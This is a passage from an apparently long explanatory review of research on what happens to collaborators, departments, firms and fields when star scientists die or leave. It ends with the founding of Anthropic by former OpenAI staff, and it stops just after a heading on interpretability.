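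All four comparisons in the table point the same way, but only the gap for funding is clearly larger than chance would produce. Funding is also the most ambiguous measure, because a large grant record is both a sign of eminence and money that the NIH can award to someone else after the star dies. Undark mentions a similar possibility for journals, whose editors may have accepted more work from newcomers because the star's circle was submitting less. If so, outsiders were held back by a lack of money or journal space rather than by timidity. The rise in non-collaborators' grants fits either explanation, because people who had become bolder would win more grants too. Azoulay and colleagues did not ask any newcomers why they entered or whether they knew of the death.

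In MIT News' *New science blooms after star researchers die, study finds*, Azoulay suggests that stars may "overstay their welcome" once they are secure at the top. The study's appendices only partly support this. Papers by non-collaborators did rise more in subfields that had been losing momentum, by 13.9% against 6.8% in busier ones. But they rose by 11.4% when the star died at 60 or younger and by only 0.9% when the star was older, the reverse of what one would expect if the problem were old scientists staying too long. The increase also tended to be larger where the star's papers had drawn on newer research than other people's in the subfield, so these stars had not generally fallen behind.

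### Collaborators as a barrier after the death

A star's collaborators may keep a subfield closed to newcomers after the star dies. Azoulay and colleagues tested six possible barriers to entry. Three describe how closed the subfield was: how similar its papers were, how often they cited each other, and how much its authors formed a clique. The other three describe the collaborators' power: the editorials they wrote (a rough sign of being a journal editor), their seats on NIH panels, and their share of the subfield's NIH funding.

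They first looked only at stars with above-median citations, since these account for most of the entry. The 2018 appendices repeat the exercise for the others. Each cell below gives the change in non-collaborators' papers where the barrier was low, then where it was high:

| Possible barrier | More-cited stars | Less-cited stars |
|---|---|---|
| Similar papers | +22.4%, +6.9% | +4.5%, +2.4% |
| Papers that cite each other | +17.5%, +10.1% | −2.1%, +13.7% |
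| Authors who form a clique | +13.8%, +6.6% | −1.8%, +5.3% |
| Collaborators who write editorials | +15.8%, +9.0% | −4.0%, +7.5% |
| Collaborators on NIH panels | +14.3%, −7.5% | −0.3%, +16.1% |
| Collaborators' share of funding | +19.0%, +8.8% | +2.9%, +5.7% |

Among the more-cited stars, entry by newcomers was always weaker where the barrier was higher. When one of these stars had collaborators on NIH panels, there was no sign of entry after the star's death. The star's influence seems to outlast them, which would explain why only some subfields are renewed after a death.

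However, five of the six comparisons point the other way for less-cited stars. Perhaps barriers matter only when a star's death leaves a large opening, but the pattern may also be a coincidence. Azoulay and colleagues call their evidence on closed subfields tentative and stress that all these comparisons are correlations. Even if deaths are random, whether a subfield is tight-knit is not, and tight-knit subfields could differ in many other ways, such as having fewer good questions left.

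### Whether science as a whole gained

The additional highly cited papers in a star's old subfields came from newcomers who had been working on something else, so they are not clearly a net gain. Azoulay and colleagues therefore checked whether non-collaborators produced more in total after a star's death, counting everything they published. The estimated change was +0.3% for papers and −2% for NIH grants, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the deaths changed the direction of research but not its overall amount. The new papers took the place of work the newcomers would have done elsewhere, and nobody knows how good that work would have been.

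The test behind this conclusion has two weaknesses. It covers only people who had published in the star's subfields before the death, because including later arrivals would have meant selecting people based on the effect being studied, but later arrivals account for most of the growth. The estimate for papers is also imprecise, and is consistent with anything from a fall of 11% to a rise of 13%. Scientists have limited time, so the most sensible reading is still that they moved effort from one subfield to another, but this reading rests more on common sense than on the test.

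The article also describes the newcomers' extra output as "largely offset" by the collaborators' losses. That is true in percentage terms but misleading about the number of papers. In the example of 100 papers, the gain was more than three times the loss. A separate estimate in the appendices, which counts papers directly, is about 0.41 more papers a year from non-collaborators and 0.15 fewer from collaborators. The work that newcomers gave up elsewhere is a stronger reason for caution.

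These findings don't mean that a field would be better off without its stars. "We are NOT saying that stars are bad for science," Graff Zivin said in Inverse's *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*. The comparison begins in the last years of a star's life, so it can't measure what the star contributed in the decades before. It also doesn't count the papers the star would have written had they lived.

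Gatekeeping may also have benefits. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that it could help people in a young field build on shared assumptions and methods, and that the prospect of shaping a field may encourage scientists to take risks early on. In a separate piece about the study, Azoulay writes that the entrants were disproportionately likely to become stars themselves, so some of them will presumably discourage the next group of outsiders.

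Azoulay and colleagues changed their verdict over the years. In a July 2015 draft, they answered the question in their title with "Sort of." They ended the 2018 abstract by judging that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", but dropped that line from the published abstract. They decline to draw policy conclusions because they can't measure the benefits of gatekeeping with their data. They also leave open whether the results apply to industrial research or to fields that need expensive equipment.

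### Related evidence since 2019

There seems to be no direct replication in any field. The closest follow-up is by Kang and colleagues, who reused 28,504 of the same subfields to study why interest in a topic sometimes collapses. They counted a two-year drop in citations as a collapse if it was among the most extreme 0.5%, and 4,480 subfields had one. They also measured how far each subfield's ideas had spread, using the distance in the scientific collaboration network between its authors and the people who cited them.

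Subfields whose ideas stayed within a close circle were more likely to collapse. Those whose ideas spread one standard deviation less than average had 74% higher odds of collapse than those whose ideas spread one standard deviation more than average. Collapse was also more common where stars had written a larger share of the papers and where their collaborators received more of the NIH funding. Kang and colleagues suggest that a star's early findings attract too much enthusiasm, which fades when others fail to extend them.

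If that is right, outsiders add papers and also test claims that the star's circle takes for granted. But the link with stars is only a correlation. Stars may choose fashionable topics, which can decline more no matter who works on them. The study also does not test whether a star's death makes a collapse more or less likely.

*Don't follow the leader*, the study of physicists, found that those who often collaborated with superstars published more and earned more citations than others. Excluding the papers they wrote with superstars eliminated this advantage, and in some cases the collaborators did worse. This might mean that working near a superstar adds little to a physicist's independent work, but it might just as easily mean that these collaborators put their best ideas into the joint papers. The study can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't follow what happens when a superstar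 is lost.

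## University departments that lost or gained leading scientists

In April 1933, just over two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law removing Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the German civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934, the government had dismissed about one in seven of the universities' physicists and chemists and nearly one in five of their mathematicians. Most of them emigrated, and the largest group eventually settled in the United States. Of the few who did not leave, most died in concentration camps or killed themselves.

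Emigration made further work with colleagues in Germany almost impossible, so the departments lost these scientists almost as completely as if they had died. But many of the scientists kept working elsewhere, as researchers who leave an AI lab usually do. The Nazi government dismissed people for their ancestry or politics, so the dismissals did not happen because departments were already failing. The economist Fabian Waldinger has used the dismissals to study what happened to colleagues, doctoral students and whole departments.

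The dismissals hit some departments much harder than others. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and 40% of its physicists, but none of its chemists. Fifteen of the country's 33 mathematics departments lost nobody. Over the previous eight years, the 41 dismissed mathematicians had written 31% of their profession's papers in leading journals and received 47% of the citations. Universities were slow to replace them, partly because the states did not want to pay a pension and a new salary for the same chair. Late in 1934 the physicist Max Wien complained to the education minister that 17 of 100 chairs were empty, when ordinary retirements would have left two or three.

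### Colleagues who kept their posts

Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at every German university from 1925 to 1938. He compared scientists whose departments had lost colleagues with those whose departments had not, and found no effect on the output of those who remained, even when the lost colleagues were very eminent. In an earlier draft (2009), he also narrowed the comparison to people with the same specialism, such as the theoretical physicists in one department, and again found no effect.

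The dismissals may also have helped the scientists who stayed, which could hide a real loss. They might have worked harder to win a vacant chair or taken over a dismissed colleague's laboratory. In the draft, Waldinger found no link between the dismissals and later promotions, and no sign that research grants had compensated the affected departments. The results were also much the same for mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who had no laboratories to inherit. Disruption and heavier teaching loads would have lowered output, so they can't explain why it didn't fall.

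Losing a coauthor of average quality did reduce a scientist's output, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, according to Waldinger's draft. Only people who had written with the dismissed scientist in the previous four years were affected. Among the medical-school coauthors studied by Azoulay and colleagues, by contrast, recent collaborators did only slightly worse than others. Part of the German loss is the joint papers that the pair could no longer write, but Waldinger also found evidence of a spillover beyond those.

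The two results are compatible because German professors seldom worked with colleagues in their own department. Only 3 to 5% of papers, depending on the subject, had a coauthor on the faculty of the same university. Scientists kept up with specialists in other cities by letter. This agrees with the finding that sharing a workplace made no detectable difference in American medical schools. But people who train a model together every day are more like the coauthors in Waldinger's study than the department colleagues, so losing a project leader could still harm a researcher at an AI lab.

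### Doctoral students

Students depended on their department much more than professors did. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) traced all 690 people who received a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He scored each department by its professors' average citation record, using only papers from before the dismissals. If the government dismissed the strongest of three professors who scored 1, 2 and 3, their department's average would fall from 2 to 1.5.

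Waldinger then used the changes that the dismissals had caused to estimate how much faculty quality mattered to students. The table shows the effect of raising it by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely departments differ:

| Outcome for the student | Average in the sample | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
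| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any work cited | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

A fall of the same size would have the opposite effect. These changes are big compared with the averages. The citation count covers papers published up to 30 years after the doctorate, so a few years of poorer training in the 1930s still affected work published in the 1960s. The students of highly cited professors suffered most, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010).

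In the abstract of another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger attributes the contrast with professors to the fact that young researchers do not yet have a professional network outside their university. A student whose supervisor had gone to New York had far fewer people to turn to than a professor in Göttingen, who could still write to someone in Munich.

The true harm may have been greater, because Waldinger's data include only people who finished a doctorate. Like the studies of coauthors, the data leave out anyone who gave up after losing a supervisor.

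### Departments over the following decades

Waldinger's third study, *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), compared how losing scientists and losing buildings to wartime bombing affected university departments' output. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. The dismissal of stars reduced output far more than the average dismissal, which Waldinger attributes to stars helping to attract other successful scientists.

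In a post for the Impact of Social Sciences blog, he cautions that the comparison may not hold today because science now relies much more on expensive equipment. AI labs are an extreme case, given what they spend on chips. The figures also don't show which would have been the better investment, since a tenth of a department's staff and a tenth of its buildings may not cost the same.

Departments did badly even though their remaining professors were unharmed. In 1934, when the education minister asked about mathematics in Göttingen, the mathematician David Hilbert replied that there was "really none any more." His answer could fairly describe the department even if the seven mathematicians who kept their posts were publishing as much as ever.

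Losing a star can lower a department's output even if the remaining professors publish as much as before. In an invented example, a department has a star who writes six papers a year and nine other professors who write two each, for a total of 24. If the government dismisses the star, the total falls to 18. A study of the nine colleagues would find no effect, because each still writes two papers. If the university then fills the post with an ordinary professor, who also writes two, the total rises to 20.

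Over the next 20 years the nine colleagues retire. With the star to attract applicants, the university could have replaced them with people who write three papers a year each, and the department would produce 33 papers a year. Without the star, it hires people much like those who left, and output stays at 20. The annual shortfall has grown from 4 papers to 13, although nobody's own output fell. Waldinger's first study could not detect this because it followed people who already had posts in 1933 and stopped in 1938.

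The scientists who left could also make it easier for others to follow. Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2022) found in *Persecution and Escape* that dismissed Jewish academics were more likely to emigrate if they had ties to people who had emigrated in 1933 or 1934. The early emigrants helped them reach the same destinations, though older ties had less effect. These academics were fleeing persecution, so the study provides little evidence on whether a star's resignation makes contented colleagues want to leave. It does suggest that someone who has already moved can strongly influence where others go, so an organisation that loses a star to a rival may then have to compete with that star for its next recruits.

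### What departments gain when they hire a star

If stars attract good recruits, departments should improve when they hire one. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *How stars matter*, tested this on evolutionary biologists at 140 universities in the United States and Canada between 1980 and 2008. They defined a star as someone in the top 10% by citation-weighted papers, a looser standard than in most of the studies of deaths. On this measure, stars produced about six times as much as other scientists on average. During the period, 106 of the departments hired at least one star, and the researchers examined what happened after the first such hire.

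Adjusted for the number of scientists, the department's output rose by about 47% after the star arrived. Leaving out papers the star wrote without coauthors from the department lowers the increase only to 46%.

It did not come from the incumbents, the scientists who were already there, either. Their average output did not clearly change, but two groups of them differed. About 9% of the incumbents had cited the star's work before the move, which Agrawal and colleagues took as a sign that they worked on related topics. This group's output rose by 96%, but most of the increase disappeared once the analysis accounted for papers written with the star. The group had also produced only about 6% of the incumbents' total output, so the rise added little to that total. The other incumbents' output fell by about 16%, perhaps because money and posts went to the star's area instead, though the fall could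 be due to chance.

The main gain came from later recruits. Scientists who joined after the star had, on average, a 64% stronger record of past work than those who joined before. The improvement was 417% for recruits on related topics and 53% for the rest, but the first group started from a very low base, so the two improved by similar amounts in absolute terms. Departments barely hired any faster than before, so the star seems to have helped them recruit stronger scientists rather than more of them.

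Most of these recruits were established scientists. Half had been publishing for nearly ten years or more, and the authors think that most came from faculty posts at other universities. When one department gained a scientist, another therefore usually lost one, and the results give little reason to think that moving stars around increases the total amount of good research.

The benefit also depended on the rank of the department the star joined. Outside the top 25 departments, output excluding the star's own work rose by about 76%. In the top 25 it did not change, and output per incumbent fell by 46%. A star adds less to the reputation of a department that already employs many eminent people. Such a department should therefore lose less of its appeal when one of them leaves, unless several leave together.

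Stars choose their jobs, so they may pick departments that are already about to improve. Agrawal and colleagues found no sign of rising output in the years before a star arrived. Developmental biology at the same universities did not improve either, though it might have if the whole university had come into money, and adjusting for federal research grants made little difference. But the estimated gain falls from 46% to 22% when the analysis allows each department its own long-term trend. Agrawal and colleagues call their findings only "suggestive" of the size of the effect, which seems right.

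### When a star leaves voluntarily

An appendix to the same study reports what happened when stars left. It estimates arrivals and departures together and allows each department its own trend, so the figures for arrivals differ from those above:

| Outcome | After a star arrives | After a star leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Department's output without the star | +24% | −17% |
| Output per incumbent | +19% (not significant) | −21% |
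| Past record of new recruits | +223% | −45% |

The estimates for recruits are unstable. The improvement after a star arrives is 64% in the main analysis and 223% here, so the direction is much more certain than the size. Still, recruits became weaker after a star left, as Waldinger's explanation for the lasting decline of German departments would predict.

The two studies disagree about whether a star's departure harms the colleagues who remain. Agrawal et al. suggest that a department's other scientists lose more from a star's departure than they gain from a star's arrival because a departing star has had years to mentor people and start projects with them. They also point out that teamwork has become far more important in science since the 1930s, which could explain why Waldinger found no loss. Both suggestions are plausible, and both would make losing a colleague more serious for a modern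 laboratory than for a German department in 1933.

But stars may also leave because a department is getting worse. The checks on earlier trends and on developmental biology concern arrivals, so they do not rule this out. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% range from a loss of about 3% to a loss of 36%. Waldinger's dismissals are the better experiment, but the American departures are closer to what happens at AI labs. The evidence is stronger for damage to recruiting than for damage to colleagues, because the damage to recruiting appears in both cases.

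### AI professors who left for companies

Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied AI professors who left universities for companies between 2004 and 2018, before the current labs dominated the field. They call this movement an unprecedented "brain drain". They examined whether students from the universities that lost professors founded AI start-ups, and how much money those start-ups raised.

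Students from the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less funding. The effect was significant for departures of tenured professors, of professors at top universities, and of specialists in deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and underlies today's AI systems. Gofman and Jin also checked whether other problems in the same city or university at the same time could explain the results, and concluded that this was unlikely.

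These professors kept doing research, and some may have achieved more in industry than they could have at a university, but their old universities lost them as teachers. Of the explanations Gofman and Jin considered, the most consistent was that founders knew less about AI. The number of start-ups measures this only indirectly, and it is a poor measure of research because it leaves out students who join large companies or become professors.

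The timing supports the idea that teaching mattered. *The AI brain drain*, from Simon Business School, summarises results from an early draft in which the effect was strongest among students who enrolled after the professor had left. These students had no chance to learn from the professor, while earlier students kept what they had learned in the professor's courses. The effect was also larger for doctoral students than for undergraduates or master's students.

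But recruiting could produce the same pattern. If the most ambitious students chose other universities after a well-known professor left, the students who enrolled afterwards would have founded fewer companies even with equally good teaching. Either way, most of the harm fell on people who arrived after the departure, so a survey of the professor's former colleagues and students would have missed it.

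## Companies that lost inventors, scientists and analysts

German professors seldom wrote papers with colleagues from their own department, which helps explain why losing those colleagues did them no measurable harm. Inventors in companies mostly work in teams, and managers can move a whole team to another project. Economists have studied inventors whose collaborators died. Studies of how firms change after a star leaves and how stars do at their next employer mostly follow people who chose to go, so their findings are correlations.

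### Inventors whose partner died

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, linked patents to US tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. Few were stars, since they had applied for only 2.5 patents on average. The team then followed the 14,150 people who had shared a patent with one of these inventors.

For each inventor who died, Jaravel and colleagues picked a living inventor with the same year of birth and number of patent applications. The 13,350 co-inventors of these living inventors formed the comparison group. The researchers did not match the co-inventors themselves, but the earnings and citations of both groups of co-inventors had followed similar paths before the deaths.

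The records don't include the cause of death, so some people probably expected their co-inventor's death. But their earnings and patents did not start to fall until afterwards, and the results held up when the team excluded inventors who had claimed tax deductions for high medical expenses. This is therefore about as strong as evidence of a causal effect on co-inventors gets in this kind of research.

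Jaravel and colleagues used the same method for inventors who had worked for the same employer without ever sharing a patent with the deceased, and for people one step further away:

| Tie to the inventor who died | What happened after the death |
|---|---|
| Had shared a patent | After eight years, earnings were 4% lower and patents weighted by citations 15% lower |
| Had the same employer but no shared patent | No loss, and a small rise in patents and citations |
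| Had shared a patent with one of the co-inventors, but had never had the same employer or lived in the same area | No detectable change |

The 4% loss, about $7,000 a year, built up gradually and was long-lasting. Jaravel and colleagues think the slow start partly reflects the time it takes to finish an invention and file a patent, because the decline was more gradual in technologies where patents take longer. Papers also take years to finish, so something similar might explain part of the delay among the medical-school coauthors, which Azoulay and colleagues attribute to leftover ideas.

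The gains among other employees may have come from promotions or from resources that the death freed. Because of these gains, a company's average could look healthy while the people who had worked most closely with the deceased were doing badly. The main analysis of these employees covers firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, where disruption should be easiest to see. A version with larger firms gave similar results.

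The loss was much larger when the deceased had been in the top 2% for citations, which agrees with the findings about elite scientists. Seniority mattered too. Co-inventors in the lowest quarter for earnings ended up about $6,600 a year worse off if they lost a partner from the highest quarter, and $2,700 worse off if the partner had also been in the lowest quarter, though both figures are imprecise. Losing a partner from a lower quarter than one's own had no clear effect.

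### Why a new partner was not enough

Jaravel and colleagues attribute the losses to "team-specific capital", which is skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only when working with particular people. For example, two engineers may learn over several projects how to divide up a problem and read each other's notes, but neither can use that knowledge with a new partner.

Most of the fall in output was in joint work. Over all the years after a death, co-inventors' patents fell by about 9%, but by only about 3% excluding patents shared with the deceased, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. Among medical-school coauthors, more than half of the decline remained after Azoulay and colleagues excluded papers written with the star. The deaths seem to have deprived the scientists mainly of a source of ideas and the inventors of a collaborator.

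The survivors' patents with other people also fell slightly, so the decline was not only the automatic loss of joint patents with the dead partner. If partners were easy to replace, patents with other people should have risen, because the survivors now had time for other projects.

The losses were also larger in closer partnerships. At least half of the co-inventors had shared only one patent with the deceased, so many ties were weak. With other measures of closeness held constant, a co-inventor who had shared all their patents with the deceased lost about $3,800 a year more than one who had shared half. That difference is roughly the size of the average loss over the whole period. Each additional year since the last joint patent reduced the loss by about $450. Azoulay and colleagues had found no clear pattern of this kind.

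Jaravel and colleagues also tested whether a colleague's death hurt people by disrupting the firm they both worked for. In pairs where one person worked for a university and the other for a private company, the losses were about as large as in the full sample, so they didn't depend on having the same employer.

Two results suggest that partners build up most of a partnership's value by working together, rather than by suiting each other from the start. If so, finding another good match isn't enough for the survivor, because a new partner will be worth less for years, however talented. Where an employer had many inventors in the same specialism, survivors found new partners faster but lost just as much. The annual loss also grew by about $1,000 for each additional year since the pair's first joint patent, so four more years added roughly as much as the average loss.

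Jaravel and colleagues caution that these last comparisons are not causal, even though the overall effect of a death is. Partnerships that began long ago may differ from recent ones in other ways. Still, the evidence that experience matters is fairly strong, because finding a good match would not by itself easily explain why new partners didn't help.

Baghai, Silva and Ye reached a similar conclusion in *Teams and Bankruptcy* by studying a different kind of loss. After US companies went bankrupt, inventors who had depended on a team produced fewer patents, and those patents had less impact. But inventors often moved to a new firm with former collaborators, and those who did became more productive. This gain could partly reflect which teams were hired together, since an employer is more likely to hire a whole team if it is a good one.

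### What firms worked on after a star left

The deaths show what happens to individual partners, but a company may respond to a loss by changing what it works on. Tzabbar and Kehoe (2014), in *Can Opportunity Emerge From Disarray?*, studied this in small US biotechnology firms between 1972 and 2003. They scored inventors by how many patents they had per year of career and how often other patents cited those patents. They counted inventors at least one standard deviation above the average as stars, and found 629 of them at 197 firms.

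The researchers counted a star as having moved if the star applied for a patent at one firm and later at another. After excluding inventors with more than 45 years in the industry, they found 90 such departures, involving only 32 firms. The method misses stars who retired or who never patented at their new employer.

Tzabbar and Kehoe measured exploitation as the share of the earlier patents cited in a firm's new patents that belonged to the firm itself. For example, if a firm's patents over three years cite 200 earlier ones, 40 of which are its own, its exploitation score is 20%. They measured exploration as the share of new applications in technology classes where the firm had never patented before.

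In the three years after a star left, firms' exploitation was 0.14 lower and their exploration 0.22 higher than at firms that had not lost one. Tzabbar and Kehoe describe these differences as 14% and 22%, but both measures are shares, so the coefficients would ordinarily mean 14 and 22 percentage points, which are bigger changes.

Some of the drop in exploitation is automatic, because stars often cite their own patents and stop doing so for the firm once they leave. The drop was largest for citations to the star's work. But the firms also cited their other patents less, so the remaining scientists seem to have moved away from lines of research that were not the star's.

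Two characteristics of the star made a difference. One was dominance, measured by the star's share of the firm's patents. The other was collaboration, measured by how widely and how often the star had invented things with colleagues:

| Star who left | Work building on the firm's own patents | Work in areas new to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Had a large share of the firm's patents | Larger fall | Smaller rise |
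| Had a small share of the firm's patents | Little change or a slight rise | Larger rise |
| Worked with many colleagues, often | Larger fall | Larger rise |
| Worked mostly apart from colleagues | Smaller fall | Smaller rise |

When a star is both dominant and collaborative, the two traits' effects on exploitation add up, but their effects on exploration are opposite.

The rise in exploration seems to depend heavily on how much the star dominated the firm's inventing. When the star's share of the firm's patents was ten percentage points larger, the rise was about 0.23 smaller, which would cancel the average rise of 0.22. The two figures come from different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a firm may not explore more at all after losing the person who did most of its inventing. Tzabbar and Kehoe think this is because a dominant star's colleagues mostly play supporting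 roles, so they have neither their own research programme nor the experience to start one.

This is the reverse of what Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found in scientific subfields, where more outsiders entered after the most eminent stars died. The difference makes sense because outsiders to a subfield already have laboratories, grants and ideas, and can turn to the subject when the star is gone. A small company has to rely on the people who are left unless it can hire.

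Exploitation fell more at firms that lost a collaborative star than at firms that lost a less collaborative one. Tzabbar and Kehoe had expected the opposite, because colleagues who had learned the star's methods could carry on using them. But the firms with collaborative stars had started from a higher level, and even after the drop they built on their own work more than the other firms did, so colleagues may have learned a good deal from the star. Those colleagues also explored more once the star had gone, perhaps because they knew how to lead a project and were now free to choose one.

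More exploration doesn't necessarily mean better research, since a patent in a new class may be worthless. Both measures are also shares, so they don't show how much a firm invents. A company could file half as many patents after a star leaves and still score higher on exploration if a larger share of them were in unfamiliar areas. The figures also cover only three years, too short for most new drugs to succeed or fail.

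A more basic problem is that a star may leave because the firm has already decided to drop the star's line of research. Such a firm would have explored more even if the star had stayed. Tzabbar and Kehoe tried to correct for this by adjusting their results for each firm's chance of losing a star, which they estimated from whether the firm had a new chief executive, had recently hired scientists or had formed new research alliances.

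The adjustment was statistically significant, which they interpret as a sign that firms already undergoing change were more likely to lose stars. But the adjustment works well only if those events affect a firm's research solely by driving stars away, and a new chief executive can also change the research directly. The finding that firms change direction around the time a star leaves is credible, but it is uncertain how much of the change the departure caused. The differences between types of star are even less certain because they come from comparisons among 32 firms.

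### Stars and potential successors

How well a firm copes with losing a star may depend on how the star affected colleagues before leaving. *Lighting the Way or Stealing the Shine?* (Kehoe and Tzabbar, 2015) examined 456 biotechnology firms from 1973 to 2003. Stars made their firms more productive, but other scientists were less likely to become leaders in innovation at firms with a star. Both productivity and the emergence of new leaders were highest when the star had broad expertise and collaborated often.

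This supports the explanation for why firms explore less after losing a dominant star. If nobody else has had the chance to lead, there is no obvious successor with a different idea to pursue. But it isn't independent confirmation, because the same two researchers did both studies, on the same industry over the same period. It is also a correlation, so firms may depend on a star because they have few other promising scientists, rather than have few because they depend on a star.

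A company that benefits from a star may therefore have problems when the star leaves. The number of other people who have led a major project would be a better sign of how the company will cope than output per year, which is high for as long as the star stays.

### How stars perform at their next employer

A star who leaves for a rival may not be as productive there. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996. These analysts study companies in one industry and advise investors on those companies' shares. They counted as stars if *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked them among the top four in their industry, based on votes by professional money managers.

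Analysts are a useful test because little else changes when they switch employers. Most worked around New York and covered the same industry for the same clients after they moved. Of the people interviewed on Wall Street, 85% said that an analyst's performance did not depend on the employer.

The results suggest otherwise. In the year after a move, 46% of the analysts did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not returned to its old level five years later. A peer-reviewed article from the same line of research, *Can They Take It With Them?*, breaks the pattern down by type of move:

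| Type of move | Change in the star's performance |
|---|---|
| To a weaker firm | Among the largest declines, lasting at least five years |
| To a firm of similar strength | A decline that lasted two years |
| To a stronger firm | No significant decline |
| Alone | Among the largest declines, lasting at least five years |
| With members of the old team | No significant decline |

Groysberg and colleagues conclude that much of a star's success is due to the employer. An analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank told them about spending three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour. But stars who moved to stronger banks, where they presumably had more support, did no better than before. The better resources may have only made up for the disruption of moving.

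Money managers judged analysts on accessibility and service as well as the quality of their research, and the magazine gave more weight to votes from larger investors. A bank with a big sales force could improve an analyst's ranking by keeping in touch with those investors, so an analyst who left the bank might lose votes without getting worse at picking shares.

Analysts also chose when to move, and banks chose whom to hire. Rivals tend to recruit people after an exceptionally good year, which is usually followed by a more ordinary one wherever the person works. Comparing movers with analysts who stayed helps only if those who stayed were equally near their peak. An analyst already in decline might have had offers only from weaker banks, and only the most respected analysts may be able to persuade a team to follow them. The differences in the table are therefore correlations, although they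 fit the causal evidence from inventors' deaths well.

Moving with colleagues doesn't guarantee success either. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 people to County NatWest, a British-owned bank that wanted to expand in the United States. The group could not rebuild its old business at the weaker firm, and most of its stars left within two years.

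The job a star is hired to do also affects performance after a move. *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* found that analysts hired to start a new activity performed worse in both the short and the long term, while those who joined an existing activity had only a short-term drop. Analysts starting a new activity declined less if they brought a group of colleagues. Stars may therefore find it harder to open up an unfamiliar area for a new employer than to join existing work.

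The star's new colleagues may suffer as well. Groysberg and colleagues report that the group a star joins often performs worse for several years, partly because the newcomer gets resources that existing staff had hoped for. Agrawal and colleagues found signs of a similar loss among biologists whose topics were unrelated to a newly hired star's. The new employer may also not keep the star for long. Of the analysts who moved, 36% left again within three years and another 29% over the next two.

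If researchers are at all like analysts, the field loses more from a star's move than it would if the star stayed as productive as before. In the earlier example of a star moving from lab A to lab B, the field lost only one paper a year because the star kept writing 12. If the star's output falls by 20%, to 9.6 papers, the field loses 3.4 papers a year.

A star who leaves alone breaks up partnerships that neither side can quickly replace. If the whole team leaves, as has happened at AI labs, the old employer loses more people but the partnerships survive. So a departure that looks worse for the company could do less damage to the field, if the new employer can give the team what it needs.

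## OpenAI after the founders of Anthropic left in 2020 and 2021

Between December 2020 and early 2021, about a dozen people left OpenAI to found Anthropic. They included the leader of the research behind GPT-3, OpenAI's most powerful language model at the time, and the head of its interpretability research, which studies how neural networks reach their answers. OpenAI's interpretability work mostly stopped for two years. Its research on training models with human feedback continued under other people and led to ChatGPT. Its capabilities research also lost several leaders, but any delay is hard to detect.

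### Who left and why

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. He and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably "focus less on product development and more on research". In *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion from the time, readers used social media and LinkedIn profiles to piece together who else had gone. Most had left by February 2021. The best-known members of the group were:

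| Person | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Set the research direction with Ilya Sutskever, and designed and led the GPT-3 research |
| Daniela Amodei (Dario's sister) | Vice-president of safety and policy |
| Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann | Built and trained GPT-3 |
| Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish | Led research on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power |
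| Tom Henighan | Worked on scaling laws and on testing GPT-3 |
| Chris Olah | Led interpretability research |
| Jack Clark | Policy director |
| Amanda Askell | Ran human evaluations of GPT-3 |

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented GPT-3, has 31 authors. Eight of them, about a quarter, went to Anthropic (everyone in the table except Daniela Amodei and Olah), but the paper's list of contributions suggests a heavier loss. Four people ran the experiments on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and only Nick Ryder stayed. OpenAI also lost Kaplan and McCandlish, who had first predicted that a giant language model would keep improving.

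The group's reasons for leaving affect any estimate of what would have happened if they had stayed. If they left because OpenAI was turning from research to products, some of the later changes would have happened even if they had stayed. If they left over a personal quarrel, their departure would be more like the sudden losses that economists have studied.

There is evidence that Amodei left over both the purpose of AI companies and personal conflict. A March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* account by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima, describes a long memo he wrote in his final weeks. In it, he divided AI companies into "market" companies, which build and sell products, and "public good" companies, which do safety research and prepare society for AI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. He also told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he would stay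 only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Greg Brockman, one of its founders. Amodei and Brockman had fought for years over credit and over who could work on language models.

Hao (2025) also concludes in *Empire of AI* that the split was about both safety and power. In Bloomberg's *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), Amodei says that disagreements about safety were not enough to make him leave, and that he no longer trusted the company's leaders. These explanations come from people who are now competitors. OpenAI's announcement, by contrast, quoted warm words from both Amodei and Altman.

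Paul Christiano, who led the team working on human feedback, left in January 2021 but did not join Anthropic. He announced a new non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021), and went on to do more theoretical work there. He has said that this kind of research was his main reason for leaving, though the timing was not entirely a coincidence. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began as a project of the centre, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. In September 2026 he returned to OpenAI as a member of the boards of the company and its non-profit, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

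### Interpretability moved with its leader

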